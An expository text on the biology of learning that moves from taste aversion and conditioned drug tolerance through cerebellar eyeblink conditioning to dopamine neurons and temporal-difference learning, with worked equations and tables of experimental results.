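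Kalat and Rozin proposed that a rat treats a new taste as possibly dangerous and gradually learns that it is safe as hours pass without illness. To test this, they let some rats drink a new protein solution four hours before poisoning and again half an hour before it. If delay weakens learning because a memory trace of the taste fades, the second drink should refresh the trace, and these rats should learn at least as strong an aversion as rats that drank only half an hour before poisoning. They learned a weaker aversion in all four versions of the experiment. In the first version, the rats that drank twice later drank a median of 7.5 ml of the solution. Rats that had drunk it only four hours before poisoning drank 5.75 ml, which was not significantly different, and rats poisoned a full day after drinking it drank 17 ml.

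This result is compatible with a theory of fading traces, because the taste is no longer new at the second drink and a familiar taste may set a weaker flag. Kalat and Rozin also point out that rats still treat a solution as familiar three weeks after a single exposure, so they can hardly have forgotten it within six hours. That is true, but the flag that makes a synapse changeable is not the memory of the taste, and it could fade while the memory remains. These experiments also could not show where in the brain signals about the flavour and the later illness converge. *A neural mechanism for learning from delayed postingestive feedback* (Zimmerman, Bolkan and colleagues, 2025) has since traced this to the amygdala.

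### Acting before the disturbance

An animal that can predict a disturbance inside its body can start to correct it early. A meal raises blood glucose, and the pancreas then releases insulin, which helps move the glucose into the tissues. But insulin release can begin before the meal. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) lists this early release alongside shivering at a cue that predicts cold.

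In *The eating paradox* (1991), Stephen Woods pointed out that animals must eat to survive, but every meal pushes their blood chemistry away from the levels the body maintains. He argued that animals learn to tolerate food much as they learn to tolerate drugs, by using cues that predict a meal to prepare for its effects. Insulin released early, in response to these cues, limits the rise in glucose. Glucose itself triggers a later release, which is a plausible teaching signal because it indicates that some insulin would have been useful sooner.

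The comparison with drugs relies on work by Shepard Siegel at McMaster University. Morphine relieves pain less with repeated use, and in *Morphine tolerance acquisition as an associative process* (1977), Siegel argued that part of this tolerance is a conditioned response to the circumstances of the injection. When rats that had previously received morphine were given a placebo in the usual injection routine, they became more sensitive to pain than normal. With real morphine, this extra sensitivity would cancel some of the relief. If he is right, repeated placebos should also extinguish tolerance.

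The same reasoning implies that a dose an animal normally survives could kill it in a place it doesn't associate with the drug. Siegel, Hinson and colleagues (1982) tested this in *Heroin "Overdose" Death*. They gave rats 15 injections of heroin, one every other day, with doses rising from 1 to 8 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. On the days between, each rat received a harmless dextrose solution in a different room. Half of these rats received heroin in their home colony and dextrose in a room with constant white noise, and for the other half the rooms were swapped. A control group received only dextrose. Finally, every rat received 15 milligrams of heroin per kilogram.

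| Where the final injection took place | Rats | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Room where the rat had received heroin | 37 | 32.4% |
| Room where the rat had received only dextrose | 42 | 64.3% |
| Either room, with no earlier heroin | 28 | 96.4% |

The two experienced groups had received the same heroin doses before, but changing the room doubled the death rate. Siegel and colleagues ran the experiment six times, and the effect went in the same direction each time. Past heroin lowered the death rate by 64 percentage points in the usual room and by only 32 in the other, so about half of the protection depended on the room. The remaining half could come from changes in the body that involve no learning, or from cues common to both rooms, such as the first effects of the drug. The rats had also received 15 dextrose injections in the other room, so it may have become a signal that no heroin was coming.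 A completely new room might have had a smaller effect.

The evidence from people is suggestive but much weaker. *The heroin overdose mystery* (Siegel, 2016) describes a man who died in a public toilet in Budapest in 1999 after taking about as much heroin as he had the day before. He had used heroin for four years, usually at home with his wife and never in a public toilet. Most of the overdoses that survivors described in interviews in Newark and Barcelona had also happened in unfamiliar settings. But these accounts rely on memory, and someone who injects in an unfamiliar place may also be hurried or hiding.

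Body temperature gives a clearer view of the learned response, because experimenters can measure it with and without the drug. Ethanol cools rats. Keramati and Gutkin describe an experiment that Mansfield and Cunningham published in 1980, in which a distinctive cue preceded a daily ethanol injection. The experimenters took each rat's temperature every half hour for two hours after the injection. The rats' temperature fell significantly on the first day, but they became tolerant, and the fall gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the experimenters presented the cue without ethanol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal. After four days of the cue alone, ethanol cooled the rats again.

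*The role of conditional drug responses in tolerance to the hypothermic effects of ethanol*, by Crowell, Hinson and Siegel, reports the same rise in body temperature after a placebo, and tolerance only when the usual cues accompanied the drug. In a similar small study of humans, Newlin gave seven men vodka and tonic in a distinctive room on two occasions and then a placebo, and their bodies reacted to the placebo in the opposite way to alcohol's usual effect.

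### Does the learned response copy the innate one?

Pavlov's dogs salivated at the metronome much as they did at food, but the rats warmed up at a cue for ethanol, which cools them. In 1977 Siegel counted morphine's pain relief as the unconditioned response, which makes the learned response its opposite. By 2016 he was defining the unconditioned response as how the nervous system responds to the drug's effects. Under that definition, ethanol's cooling is part of the stimulus, the body's effort to warm up is the response, and the cue produces the same response earlier.

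The new definition would be empty if researchers could apply it only after seeing the direction of the learned response. It needs separate evidence that the body corrects the disturbance before any learning. Siegel's evidence is that even during a first dose, a drug's effects decline while its level in the body is still high.

But a plain copy raises the same difficulty as ducking under a golf ball. If early warming prevents the fall in temperature, the innate correction has nothing left to do. Should the learned response then fade for lack of a teacher? It need not, if the teaching signal is the remaining deviation in temperature. Suppose ethanol alone would cool the rat by $d$ degrees and the learned response warms it by $w$. The simplest error-correcting rule is

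$$\Delta w = \eta\,(d - w)$$

With $\eta = 0.3$, eight days of training would bring $w$ to about 94 per cent of $d$. When $w$ equals $d$, the error is zero, so the response persists. If the rat then gets no ethanol, $d$ is 0, the rat becomes too warm, and $w$ starts to shrink. Rats in the 1980 experiment showed this pattern, but that does not prove that they use such a rule.

An experiment with mice supports the idea that the fall in temperature, rather than the ethanol itself, is the teaching signal. *The importance of experience in the development of tolerance* reports that mice given ethanol for five days in chambers at 36°C, warm enough to offset the cooling, developed no tolerance. When they were given ethanol at room temperature on the sixth day, they cooled about as much as mice that had never had it before. Mice that had spent all six days at room temperature were tolerant, with the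 same concentration of ethanol in the blood and brain. The paper rules out conditioned responses as the cause of the difference. That conclusion seems too strong, because if the US is the fall in temperature, the warm mice never experienced it and had nothing to associate with the cues.

Cunningham and Hallett, in *Taste cues control ethanol-induced conditioned taste avoidance but not conditioned tolerance*, gave rats one flavour before ethanol and another before salt water, 16 times each. The rats came to avoid the flavour that preceded ethanol, and they became tolerant to ethanol's cooling effect, but the flavour made no difference to how much tolerance they showed. From the same injections, they had evidently learned to avoid the flavour but not to warm up in response to it. Selectivity may therefore depend on which response the animal is learning, as well as on the cue and the drug.

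## Climbing fibres as the cerebellum's teaching signal, 1969 to 1998

Behavioural experiments could not show where in the brain a cue and its teaching signal converge. For one learned response, a rabbit's blink at a tone, researchers traced the site to the cerebellum. The cerebellum's wiring is unusually regular, and in 1967 John Eccles, Masao Ito and János Szentágothai described it cell by cell in *The Cerebellum as a Neuronal Machine*. By 1971, two theorists had independently used the book to propose how the circuit learns.

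### The circuit

The cerebellum receives its context signals through *mossy fibres*. Many of these start in the pontine nuclei of the brainstem. In rats, these nuclei receive input from virtually every area of the cerebral cortex, according to *Anatomy of Cerebro-cerebellar Circuits in Motor Control* (Ruigrok and Gao, 2026). Other mossy fibres carry signals from the muscles, joints, skin and balance organs. Mossy fibres excite *granule cells*, the most numerous neurons in the brain. Each granule cell receives input from about four mossy fibres. Its axon rises towards the surface of the cerebellum, splits into a T and runs for a millimetre or more in each direction as a *parallel fibre*.

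The parallel fibres run through the flat, fan-shaped dendrites of the *Purkinje cells*. About 200,000 of them cross each Purkinje cell, and almost every one makes a single excitatory synapse on it. Purkinje cells provide the only output of the cerebellar cortex. They inhibit the *cerebellar nuclei*, clusters of neurons deep in the cerebellum that send commands to other parts of the brain. Steady firing by a Purkinje cell therefore reduces the activity of these neurons, and a pause in its firing lifts this inhibition.

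Each Purkinje cell also receives one *climbing fibre* from the inferior olive. The fibre spreads over the dendrites and makes more than 1,000 contacts, which together form one of the most powerful excitatory connections in the brain (Najafi and Medina, 2013, *Beyond "all-or-nothing" climbing fibers*).

The two inputs produce different electrical events. Parallel fibres influence the *simple spikes*, ordinary impulses that a resting Purkinje cell fires perhaps 20 to 50 times a second. A climbing fibre triggers a *complex spike*, a fast initial peak followed by several smaller ones 2 to 3 milliseconds apart. The simple spikes then pause for 15 to 30 milliseconds. Complex spikes occur only about once a second, so they can add little to the cell's output. An electrode beside one Purkinje cell can therefore record both the output of a learned predictor and, if the theorists were right, its teaching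 signal.

### Marr and Albus

David Marr developed his theory as a doctoral student at Cambridge. In *A Theory of Cerebellar Cortex* (1969), he proposed that each cell in the olive responds to a command from the cerebrum for one small "elemental movement". While someone practises an action, the cerebrum has to issue these commands one after another. Each command also reaches a Purkinje cell through its climbing fibre, while the parallel fibres carry the context in which the movement is needed. Any parallel fibre active within about 50 to 100 milliseconds of the climbing fibre gets a stronger synapse with the Purkinje cell. Eventually the context alone makes the Purkinje cell fire and produces the movement, which creates the context for the next one, so the cerebrum only has to start the action.

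Marr also explained why the cerebellum needs so many granule cells. Suppose two situations activate equally many mossy fibres and have 80 per cent of them in common. If a granule cell fires only when four particular mossy fibres are all active, the two situations will share about $0.8^4$, or 41 per cent, of their active granule cells. With a 50 per cent overlap in mossy fibres, the figure drops to 6 per cent. The Purkinje cell can therefore learn one situation without responding to every similar one. Marr estimated that each Purkinje cell could store more than 200 situations before it had strengthened too many synapses to tell them apart. He expected fewer than one granule cell in twenty to be active at a time. Recordings during several behaviours have found much denser activity, but Hull notes in *Prediction signals in the cerebellum* (2020) that dense activity can also distinguish situations.

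James Albus, who worked at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, independently reached a similar theory. In *A Theory of Cerebellar Function*, Albus (1971) compared the Purkinje cell to a Perceptron, an early artificial neural network that changes its connections only after a wrong answer. He also described the circuit in Pavlov's terms, with the climbing fibre's burst as the US, the pause that follows it as the unconditioned response, and the pattern of mossy fibre activity as the CS. For the CS to produce a pause by itself, the active parallel fibres must excite the Purkinje cell less than before. Albus therefore concluded that learning weakens their synapses, whereas Marr had proposed that it strengthens them.

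Weakening the synapses suits the anatomy better. Marr had to assume that the nervous system could somehow turn increased firing in an inhibitory cell into a movement. If the synapses weaken instead, the Purkinje cell fires fewer simple spikes and inhibits the cerebellar nuclei less, so they can drive the movement directly.

Albus was also worried about stability. If a synapse strengthened whenever the two cells it connects fired together, each increase would make the next one larger. After enough practice, all these synapses would reach their maximum strength, erasing the differences that training had produced. Weakening stops by itself, because once the Purkinje cell pauses at the right time, there are no wrong spikes left to correct. This objection to strengthening is weaker against Marr's own rule, in which the climbing fibre controls the change and a synapse is either fully strengthened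 or not strengthened at all.

The two theories also differ on where the error arises. In Marr's theory, the climbing fibre supplies a target, and the synapses change whether or not the Purkinje cell already responds correctly. In Albus's, the climbing fibre marks when the cell should pause, but the synapses weaken only if the cell fires at that moment, so the cell itself compares its output with the target.

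### Long-term depression

Marr wrote that if the synapses between parallel fibres and Purkinje cells did not strengthen in the way he described, "the theory collapses". In 1982 Ito, Sakurai and Tongroach reported the opposite change, a weakening, in rabbits. The nerve from each ear's balance organ excites Purkinje cells through mossy and parallel fibres. For 25 seconds, the experimenters stimulated one of these nerves 20 times a second while stimulating the inferior olive four times a second. The Purkinje cells then responded less to that nerve, and the reduction could last for an hour. Their response to the other ear's nerve, which the experimenters had not paired with the olive, did not fall. Applying glutamate, the parallel fibres' transmitter, directly to a Purkinje cell while stimulating the olive also made the cell less sensitive to glutamate, which indicated that the change was in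 the Purkinje cell and not in the fibres.

This effect is called *long-term depression*. At the molecular level, the Purkinje cell removes glutamate receptors from the synapse, and it puts them back when the parallel fibre is active without the climbing fibre. Lasting changes usually take at least tens of pairings, according to Gilbert (2021), in *Gating by Memory*. A simple version of the rule is

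$$\Delta w_j = -\eta\, x_j\,(c - c_0)$$

Here $w_j$ is the strength of the synapse from parallel fibre $j$, $x_j$ is the flag that the fibre's recent activity has left there, and $\eta$ is a learning rate, as before. The variable $c$ is 1 if the climbing fibre fires within a certain time window and 0 otherwise, and $c_0$ is the chance that it would have fired in that window anyway. The rule is a case of the three-factor rule, with $-(c - c_0)$ as the third factor.

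For a climbing fibre that fires spontaneously once a second, $c_0$ is about 0.2 in a 200-millisecond window. Suppose $\eta = 0.1$, and a tone activates a parallel fibre whose synapse has strength 1. If an air puff makes the climbing fibre fire, the synapse changes by $-0.1 \times (1 - 0.2) = -0.08$ and drops to 0.92. A silent parallel fibre has $x_j = 0$, so its synapse stays the same. If the tone comes again and the climbing fibre does not fire, the first synapse recovers by 0.02.

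The same numbers show how a Purkinje cell could learn from a climbing fibre that often fires for no reason. Without a puff, the fibre fires in a fifth of the windows, weakening the synapse by 0.08 each time. In the other four fifths, it is silent and the synapse regains 0.02 each time. These changes cancel on average, so only firing that regularly follows a particular context has a lasting effect.

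A related objection is that a single all-or-nothing impulse can't indicate the size of an error. A climbing fibre can indicate it over many trials if larger errors make the fibre more likely to fire. Najafi and Medina propose that even one event could carry some of this information, since a climbing fibre fires in bursts of one to six spikes and other inputs can alter how much calcium enters the Purkinje cell's dendrites. But the variations in burst length are small and unreliable, and Gilbert argues that the signal is in effect binary.

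Long-term depression certainly occurs, but its role in learning real movements is less certain. According to Gilbert, later experiments failed to confirm the role theorists had expected. The Japanese encyclopaedia article *マーの小脳理論* ("Marr's theory of the cerebellum") keeps the idea that climbing fibres supervise learning, but finds little support for most of Marr's other proposals, including that learning strengthens synapses and that the cerebellum has only one kind of changeable synapse. Albus had proposed a second kind, from parallel fibres to the small inhibitory cells that act on Purkinje cells. These synapses do change, but paired activity strengthens them, whereas Albus expected them to weaken.

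### The learned blink

Richard Thompson's laboratory studied the cerebellum through behaviour. *The Role of the Cerebellum in Classical Conditioning of Discrete Behavioral Responses* (Thompson and Steinmetz, 2009) reviews its experiments, which began in 1980. Rabbits heard a tone for 350 milliseconds, and a puff of air hit one eye during the last 100 milliseconds. On the first day of training, rabbits blink only at the puff. By the third day they make small blinks before it, and by the fifth day large ones that peak at about the time of the puff.

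The researchers found neurons in the *interpositus*, one of the cerebellar nuclei, that fired more before each learned blink, in a pattern that matched the blink's form. Destroying this region abolished the learned blink but left the reflex blink at the puff unchanged. The reflex survives because it has its own path, in which the trigeminal nucleus in the brainstem receives signals from the face and relays them to the neurons that control the eyelid. Rabbits with a lesion on one side could still learn to blink with the other eye, so the lesion had not simply made them deaf or inattentive. Some rabbits never blinked at the tone after the operation, even with daily training for as long as a year.

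A lesion might destroy the memory, or it might only cut the path from the memory to the muscles. *Cerebellar Substrates for Error Correction in Motor Conditioning* (Gluck, Allen and colleagues, 2001) describes how experimenters distinguished the two by using drugs or cooling to switch off parts of the circuit during training. When they switched off the red nucleus, a relay between the interpositus and the motor neurons, the rabbits did not blink at the tone during training. The rabbits gave full learned blinks once the relay was working again, so they had learned without being able to show it. When the experimenters switched off the interpositus instead, the rabbits later had to learn from the beginning.

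The memory therefore seems to form in the cerebellum, but not necessarily in its cortex, where Marr and Albus placed it. After large lesions of the cerebellar cortex that spared the interpositus, rabbits still blinked at the tone, but less well, and the eye closed and reopened before the puff arrived. Thompson and Steinmetz conclude that the essential memory is in the interpositus, which, like the cortex, receives mossy and climbing fibres, and that the cortex helps with timing and normal learning. If so, the climbing fibres can still carry the teaching signal, but much of the resulting learning happens outside the parallel-fibre synapses.

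In 1986 Mauk, Steinmetz and Thompson ran a more direct test by replacing the air puff with a brief electric current in the inferior olive. The current produced a blink or some other movement, depending on where the electrode was, and after enough pairings the tone produced the same movement. The laboratory had also found that stimulating the pontine nuclei could replace the tone. In 1989 it combined the two methods, pairing stimulation of the pontine nuclei with stimulation of the olive. Rabbits trained this way, without a tone or puff, learned a blink identical to that of rabbits with ordinary training.

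These experiments show that artificial signals along the two paths are enough for learning. They are weaker evidence that a natural air puff causes learning in the same way. Electric current also excites other fibres that pass near the electrode, a problem that later optogenetic tests could largely avoid.

The hardwired parts of the blink circuit are unusually easy to identify. A puff of air excites the olive through the trigeminal nucleus before any training. Stimulating the critical region of the interpositus makes an untrained rabbit blink, so the path from there to the eyelid is also already in place. Training only has to connect the tone to an output that already closes the eye.

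### Subtracting the prediction

A further path runs from the interpositus back to the inferior olive, and it is inhibitory. In the 1980s Thompson, Donegan, Gluck and Steinmetz suggested that this path performs the subtraction in the Rescorla–Wagner rule. The puff excites the olive by an amount that corresponds to $\lambda$. The learned output of the interpositus inhibits it by an amount that corresponds to $\Sigma V$. The difference determines how far the climbing fibre's average firing rate, $\bar{c}$, departs from its background rate:

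$$\bar{c} - c_0 \;\propto\; \lambda - \Sigma V$$

The sum is essential. A synapse that merely approached its own limit would also learn quickly at first and then more slowly. Gilbert's basic equation for depression works this way:

$$L_n = L_{n-1} + k\,(T_n - L_{n-1})$$

Here $L_n$ is how depressed one synapse is after trial $n$, $k$ is a learning rate, and $T_n$ is 1 if the climbing fibre fires and 0 otherwise. This looks like the Rescorla–Wagner rule, but it compares the climbing fibre's firing only with the history of a single synapse. If the climbing fibre kept firing at every puff, a light added to a fully trained tone would condition as fast as if the rabbit had never heard the tone. The loop prevents this because every cue that helps drive the interpositus also helps inhibit the olive.

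| Trial | $\lambda$ | $\Sigma V$ reaching the olive | Climbing fibre | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New tone, puff | 1 | 0 | Well above background | Tone gains strength |
| Trained tone, puff | 1 | 1 | At background | No change |
| Trained tone with new light, puff | 1 | 1 | At background | Light gains nothing |
| Trained tone, no puff | 0 | 1 | Below background | Tone loses strength |
| Trained tone with new light, puff, loop blocked | 1 | 0 | Well above background | Light gains strength |

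In 1998, Kim, Krupa and Thompson tested the prediction in the last row. They first trained rabbits with a tone and a puff, and then added a light. During this second stage, they gave some rabbits picrotoxin in the inferior olive. The drug stops the inhibitory transmitter GABA from working. The rabbits given the drug learned to blink at the light, while the others showed the usual blocking. Recordings also showed that the olive's input to the cerebellum fell as rabbits learned.

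The experiment is good evidence that blocking depends on inhibition in the olive, and the anatomy makes the interpositus the likely source. A simpler explanation might be that a rabbit that closes its eye in time protects it from the puff, so the olive may receive no signal that needs subtracting. If this were the whole explanation, picrotoxin in the olive should have made no difference, provided the rabbits still blinked at the tone. But the drug blocks all GABA inhibition in the olive, including any that does not come from the interpositus. It may also have made the puff's signal stronger than normal, which could itself have prevented blocking, since Kamin's rats learned about an added light when he raised the shock.

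The fourth row of the table describes extinction. The tone still causes the interpositus to inhibit the olive, but no puff arrives to balance the inhibition, so the climbing fibre fires less than usual. *Inhibition of climbing fibres is a signal for the extinction of conditioned eyelid responses*, by Medina, Nores and Mauk, later identified this drop as the signal that drives extinction. The firing rate cannot drop far when the fibre fires only once a second, which is why the synapse in the worked example recovered only a quarter of what it had lost. The Rescorla–Wagner model usually includes a similar asymmetry, with a lower $\beta$ for trials without a US.

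Gluck and colleagues also expected the cerebellum and nearby brainstem to produce the kinds of learning that the rule explains, and the hippocampus and related areas of cortex to be necessary for the kinds it does not. Their simulations were consistent with this division. If they are right, latent inhibition, which the rule does not explain, should require more than the cerebellar loop.

### Who decides what counts as an error?

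Many accounts of the cerebellum describe climbing fibres as signalling "motor errors". When an air puff hits the eye, the puff itself counts as the error, and an evolved pathway carries the signal from the eye to the part of the olive that serves the eyelid. When a tennis serve lands in the net, no receptor detects that the racket was two degrees too low, so some circuit would have to turn the sight of the ball into separate corrections for the shoulder, elbow and wrist.

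Experiments on reaching have not settled the matter. Gilbert mentions an early report that monkeys' complex spikes increased when their reaching movements were wrong, which seemed to confirm the theory. In later studies that Hull reviews, complex spikes instead reflected things such as where the hand was about to go. In other recordings, some climbing fibres responded to cues for reward, and those cues are hard to describe as motor errors.

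Marr proposed that the cerebrum decides what the cerebellum learns. He argued that receptors could not teach a fast movement, because their signals would reach the olive after the context had changed, and the Purkinje cell would learn the wrong context. He concluded that the olive must receive a copy of the cerebrum's command. This makes the cerebellum much like Byrnes's "accelerator", but it does not explain how the cerebrum finds the right commands. Marr thought receptors could teach balance and posture, however, because the context changes slowly. A child learning to stand, for example, could use signals from the balance organs.

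In *Is the Cerebellum a Smith Predictor?* (1993), Miall, Weir, Wolpert and Stein proposed that the cerebellum learns to predict delayed sensory feedback. They borrowed the idea from a controller that the engineer Otto Smith designed in the 1950s for industrial processes with long delays. If a hand moves at 50 centimetres a second and feedback about its position takes 0.2 seconds to arrive, the feedback places the hand 10 centimetres behind where it really is. A controller that relied on this feedback would correct too late and overshoot.

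A Smith predictor contains two models. One uses a copy of the motor command to predict at once where the hand is now, $\hat{y}(t)$. The other represents the delay, $\delta$, and holds each prediction back until the matching feedback arrives. The error is the difference between the two:

$$e(t) = y(t-\delta) - \hat{y}(t-\delta)$$

If the first model's prediction for the hand's position 0.2 seconds ago was 20 centimetres, and the feedback now gives 19, the error is −1 centimetre. The controller can add this to the current prediction of 30 and act as if the hand were at 29. The same error also trains the first model to predict better.

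On this account, the target is the sensory signal that arrives a moment later. The genome would have to route suitable signals to each predictor, but no circuit would need a list of mistakes or advance knowledge of the right movement. The feedback delay that worried Marr also becomes manageable. He had considered delaying the mossy-fibre signals to match the late feedback, but rejected the idea as inefficient. A Smith predictor depends on such a delay, and a synaptic flag that lasts long enough could serve a similar purpose.

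But an accurate prediction doesn't guarantee a good movement. A tennis player's cerebellum could predict perfectly that a serve will hit the net. To improve the serve, another circuit has to assign a higher value to the ball landing elsewhere and use the prediction to select a different swing. The rabbit doesn't need this extra step, because its interpositus already has a path to the eyelid, so a prediction of the puff can close the eye by itself.

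## Dopamine and temporal-difference learning, 1988 to 2026

A climbing fibre carries a teaching signal to a handful of Purkinje cells, whereas a single dopamine neuron can reach a large part of the striatum. Most dopamine neurons lie in two neighbouring parts of the midbrain, the *ventral tegmental area* and the *substantia nigra*. By the 1990s, plenty of evidence linked them to reward. Rats would press a bar to stimulate dopamine pathways electrically, often in preference to food, and drugs that block dopamine receptors made rats slower to learn to press a bar for food. A theory from computer science made sense of the neurons' activity.

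### Correcting one prediction with the next

A Rescorla–Wagner learner waits for the outcome and corrects its prediction once per trial. In 1988 Richard Sutton, who had worked with Andrew Barto on models of conditioning, published a method that can learn at every moment in between. *Temporal-difference (TD) learning* computes an error from two successive predictions:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(\text{next}) - V(\text{now}), \qquad V(\text{now}) \leftarrow V(\text{now}) + \alpha\,\delta$$

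$V(\text{now})$, the *value* of the present situation, is the learner's estimate of all the reward still to come. $V(\text{next})$ is the same estimate one step later, $r$ is any reward that arrives during the step, and $\alpha$ is a learning rate. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. The reward still to come should equal what arrives in this step plus what comes after it. If the estimates don't match, the learner moves the earlier one towards the later one, which is based on more information. When nothing follows the outcome, $V(\text{next})$ is 0 and the error is $r - V(\text{now})$, which is the Rescorla–Wagner error with $r$ in place of $\lambda$.

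Suppose a rat hears a tone, sees a light, hears a click and then gets food worth 1. Let $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 1$, and let every value start at 0. On the first trial, the tone and the light gain nothing, because the cue after each one has a value of 0. The click leads to food, so its error is 1 and its value rises to 0.5. On the second trial, the light gains 0.25 before the food arrives, because the click that follows it now has a value of 0.5. The tone first gains value on the third trial, from the light.

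The table gives the error at the moment of each event. The tone comes at an unpredictable time, so the error at its onset equals the tone's value at the start of the trial.

| Trial | Tone | Light | Click | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| After many trials | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

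Apart from rounding, every row adds up to 1, the size of the reward. With $\gamma = 1$, learning leaves the total error on a trial unchanged and moves it to earlier moments. (With $\gamma = 0.9$, the final values would be 1 for the click, 0.9 for the light and 0.81 for the tone.)

Food directly corrects only the click's prediction. In the first five trials, the three cues' predictions receive twelve corrections, seven of which come from a later cue's prediction. In a chain of a hundred steps, food would directly correct only the last one. But all the value in the chain comes from $r$. If the food stops, the click's prediction has an error of −1 on the next trial and loses half its value. The loss then spreads back to the light and the tone until all three predictions are at 0. If a learner started with every prediction at 0 and never received any $r$, it would have no errors to correct. Innate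 circuits have to supply $r$, as they do $\lambda$.

The method also explains why the pigeons learned to peck at a signal that came before a red square, even though no food followed. When the square appears, the predicted reward jumps, so the signal just before it gains value. The food fails to arrive only later, and this lowers the value of the square.

To learn *when* food will come, the learner needs inputs that mark the time since the cue. In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) represented each cue as a series of signals, each with its own weight. The first is active one time step after the cue, the second after two, and so on. They acknowledged that virtually nothing was known about how the brain represents a cue over such periods, and critics of the theory have since focused on its assumption that the brain has such a series of signals.

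### Bursts and dips in monkeys

Wolfram Schultz had spent more than a decade recording from single dopamine neurons in monkeys. When a monkey touched a morsel of apple or received a drop of juice, between 55 and 80 per cent of the neurons fired a short burst, much the same for either reward. A puff of air on the hand or a drop of salt water in the mouth did not cause this burst. Schultz then trained monkeys to touch a lever for juice when a small light came on. After several days the neurons fired at the light and no longer responded to the juice. If a monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' firing dropped well below its usual rate exactly when the juice should have come, more than a second after the light.

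These three patterns match $\delta$ closely. The responses in the untrained monkey resemble the first row of the table, those in the trained monkey resemble the last, and missing juice gives a negative error. Schultz and colleagues also mention a test in which juice came half a second early or late. The neurons fired when the juice arrived in both cases, but dipped at the usual time only when it was late. The simple row of timing signals would also produce a dip after early juice, because the light still predicts juice at the usual time. The monkeys' neurons behaved as if the early juice had cancelled that prediction.

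The error is a single number and does not distinguish one reward from another. Schultz and colleagues pointed out that an animal that learned from this number alone might learn to approach food when it was thirsty. They expected other circuits to supply the missing information.

Recordings like these can show that the neurons' activity resembles a TD error, but not that the activity causes learning. They also leave open a simpler account, in which a neuron comes to respond to any cue that often precedes juice.

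### Blocking and unblocking

Kamin's blocking design separates the effect of prediction error from the effect of pairing a cue with a reward. Waelti, Dickinson and Schultz (2001) used it with monkeys in *Dopamine responses comply with basic assumptions of formal learning theory*. Picture A came before juice and picture B did not. The experimenters then added picture X to A and picture Y to B, and gave juice equally often after both pairs. Because A already predicted juice, the juice was a surprise only after B and Y. When the experimenters tested X and Y alone, the monkeys licked for a median of 323 milliseconds after Y and 0 after X, though their eye movements showed that they had looked at both.

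Of 85 dopamine neurons, 39 responded to Y but not X, and none responded only to X. Another 16 responded to both and 30 to neither. During the training with pairs of pictures, juice had activated 19 of 38 neurons after B and Y, but only 9 of the 38 after A and X. Later, the absence of juice depressed 30 of the 85 neurons after Y and one after X. Most of the neurons that responded to X had also responded to B before B was paired with juice, so they may not have distinguished between similar pictures. Since X and Y had been paired with juice equally often, pairing alone cannot explain the difference. But some other signal could have caused the learning, and the dopamine neurons could have only reflected it.

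In *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013) taught rats that a sound meant sugar water, then added a flashing light to the sound for four days. In one group, a laser activated dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area each time the sugar arrived, when these neurons would normally have been quiet. A second group got the laser but lacked the light-sensitive protein that lets it activate the neurons, and a third received the stimulation between trials. When the light was first tested by itself, the first group went to the sugar port much more than the other two, but over all three test trials the difference fell just short of statistical significance. In further experiments, the team replaced the sugar with plain water or nothing. Stimulation at the usual time of the sugar slowed the loss of the learned response,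 and part of this effect lasted into the next day, when the rats received no stimulation.

So extra dopamine activity at the time of a reward is enough to cause learning. It is less clear whether the laser imitated an error or made the reward bigger. The two are the same in the TD equation, because adding a fixed amount to $\delta$ has the same effect as adding it to $r$. Kamin's stronger shock had also undone blocking. Steinberg and colleagues therefore let other rats drink two flavours of sugar water and paired one with stimulation. The rats did not come to prefer that flavour, which counts against a simple increase in the reward's value.

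Later experiments gave conflicting results about what the stimulation teaches. According to the review *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity*, monkeys came to prefer a picture followed by juice and dopamine stimulation to one followed by juice alone, and their dopamine neurons responded more to the preferred picture. But *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (Sharpe, Batchelor and colleagues, 2020) reports three experiments with rats in which cues present during the stimulation did not acquire value. The rats instead learned which event followed which cue, even when neither was a reward.

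In TD learning, the dopamine burst at a trained cue must also act as an error signal for whatever came before it. Maes, Sharpe and colleagues, in *Causal evidence supporting the proposal that dopamine transients function as temporal difference prediction errors* (2020), suppressed this burst in rats. The rats then failed to learn about a new cue that preceded the trained one, but they still showed blocking. If the burst were the prediction itself, suppressing it should also have disrupted blocking.

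### Looking forwards or backwards

A TD learner sees a cue and predicts what will follow. An animal could also start from the reward and look back for its cause. Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, proposed that dopamine supports this second kind of learning. In their model, the brain stores how often a reward was *preceded* by a cue, compares that with how often the cue occurs anyway, and turns the result into a forecast with Bayes' rule:

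$$P(\text{reward after cue}) = P(\text{cue before reward}) \times \frac{P(\text{reward})}{P(\text{cue})}$$

The two probabilities can be very different. If every reward follows a tone but only a tenth of tones are followed by a reward, the forward probability is 10 per cent and the backward one is 100 per cent. On this account, dopamine marks an event as important enough for the animal to learn its cause. Food has this status from the start, and a cue can acquire it.

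Jeong and colleagues measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, the part of the striatum where the evidence for TD errors is best, and ran eleven tests for which the theories predict different results. In the simplest test, mice with no experience of laboratory tasks received drops of sugar water at random, about every 12 seconds. TD errors should have been largest for the first drops, which were the least expected, but dopamine responses grew with experience in every mouse. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so they did not need to learn that the sugar water was good.

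Two other results are also hard to explain with TD. In one test, the experimenters lengthened the delay between a cue and sugar from 3 to 9 seconds. The mice soon adjusted the timing of their licking, but their dopamine response to the cue hardly changed, even though the reward came later. In the other, two cues came in sequence before the sugar, and the experimenters suppressed dopamine from the start of the second cue until the reward. This prevented learning in their TD simulations, but every mouse learned, and the first cue came to trigger dopamine.

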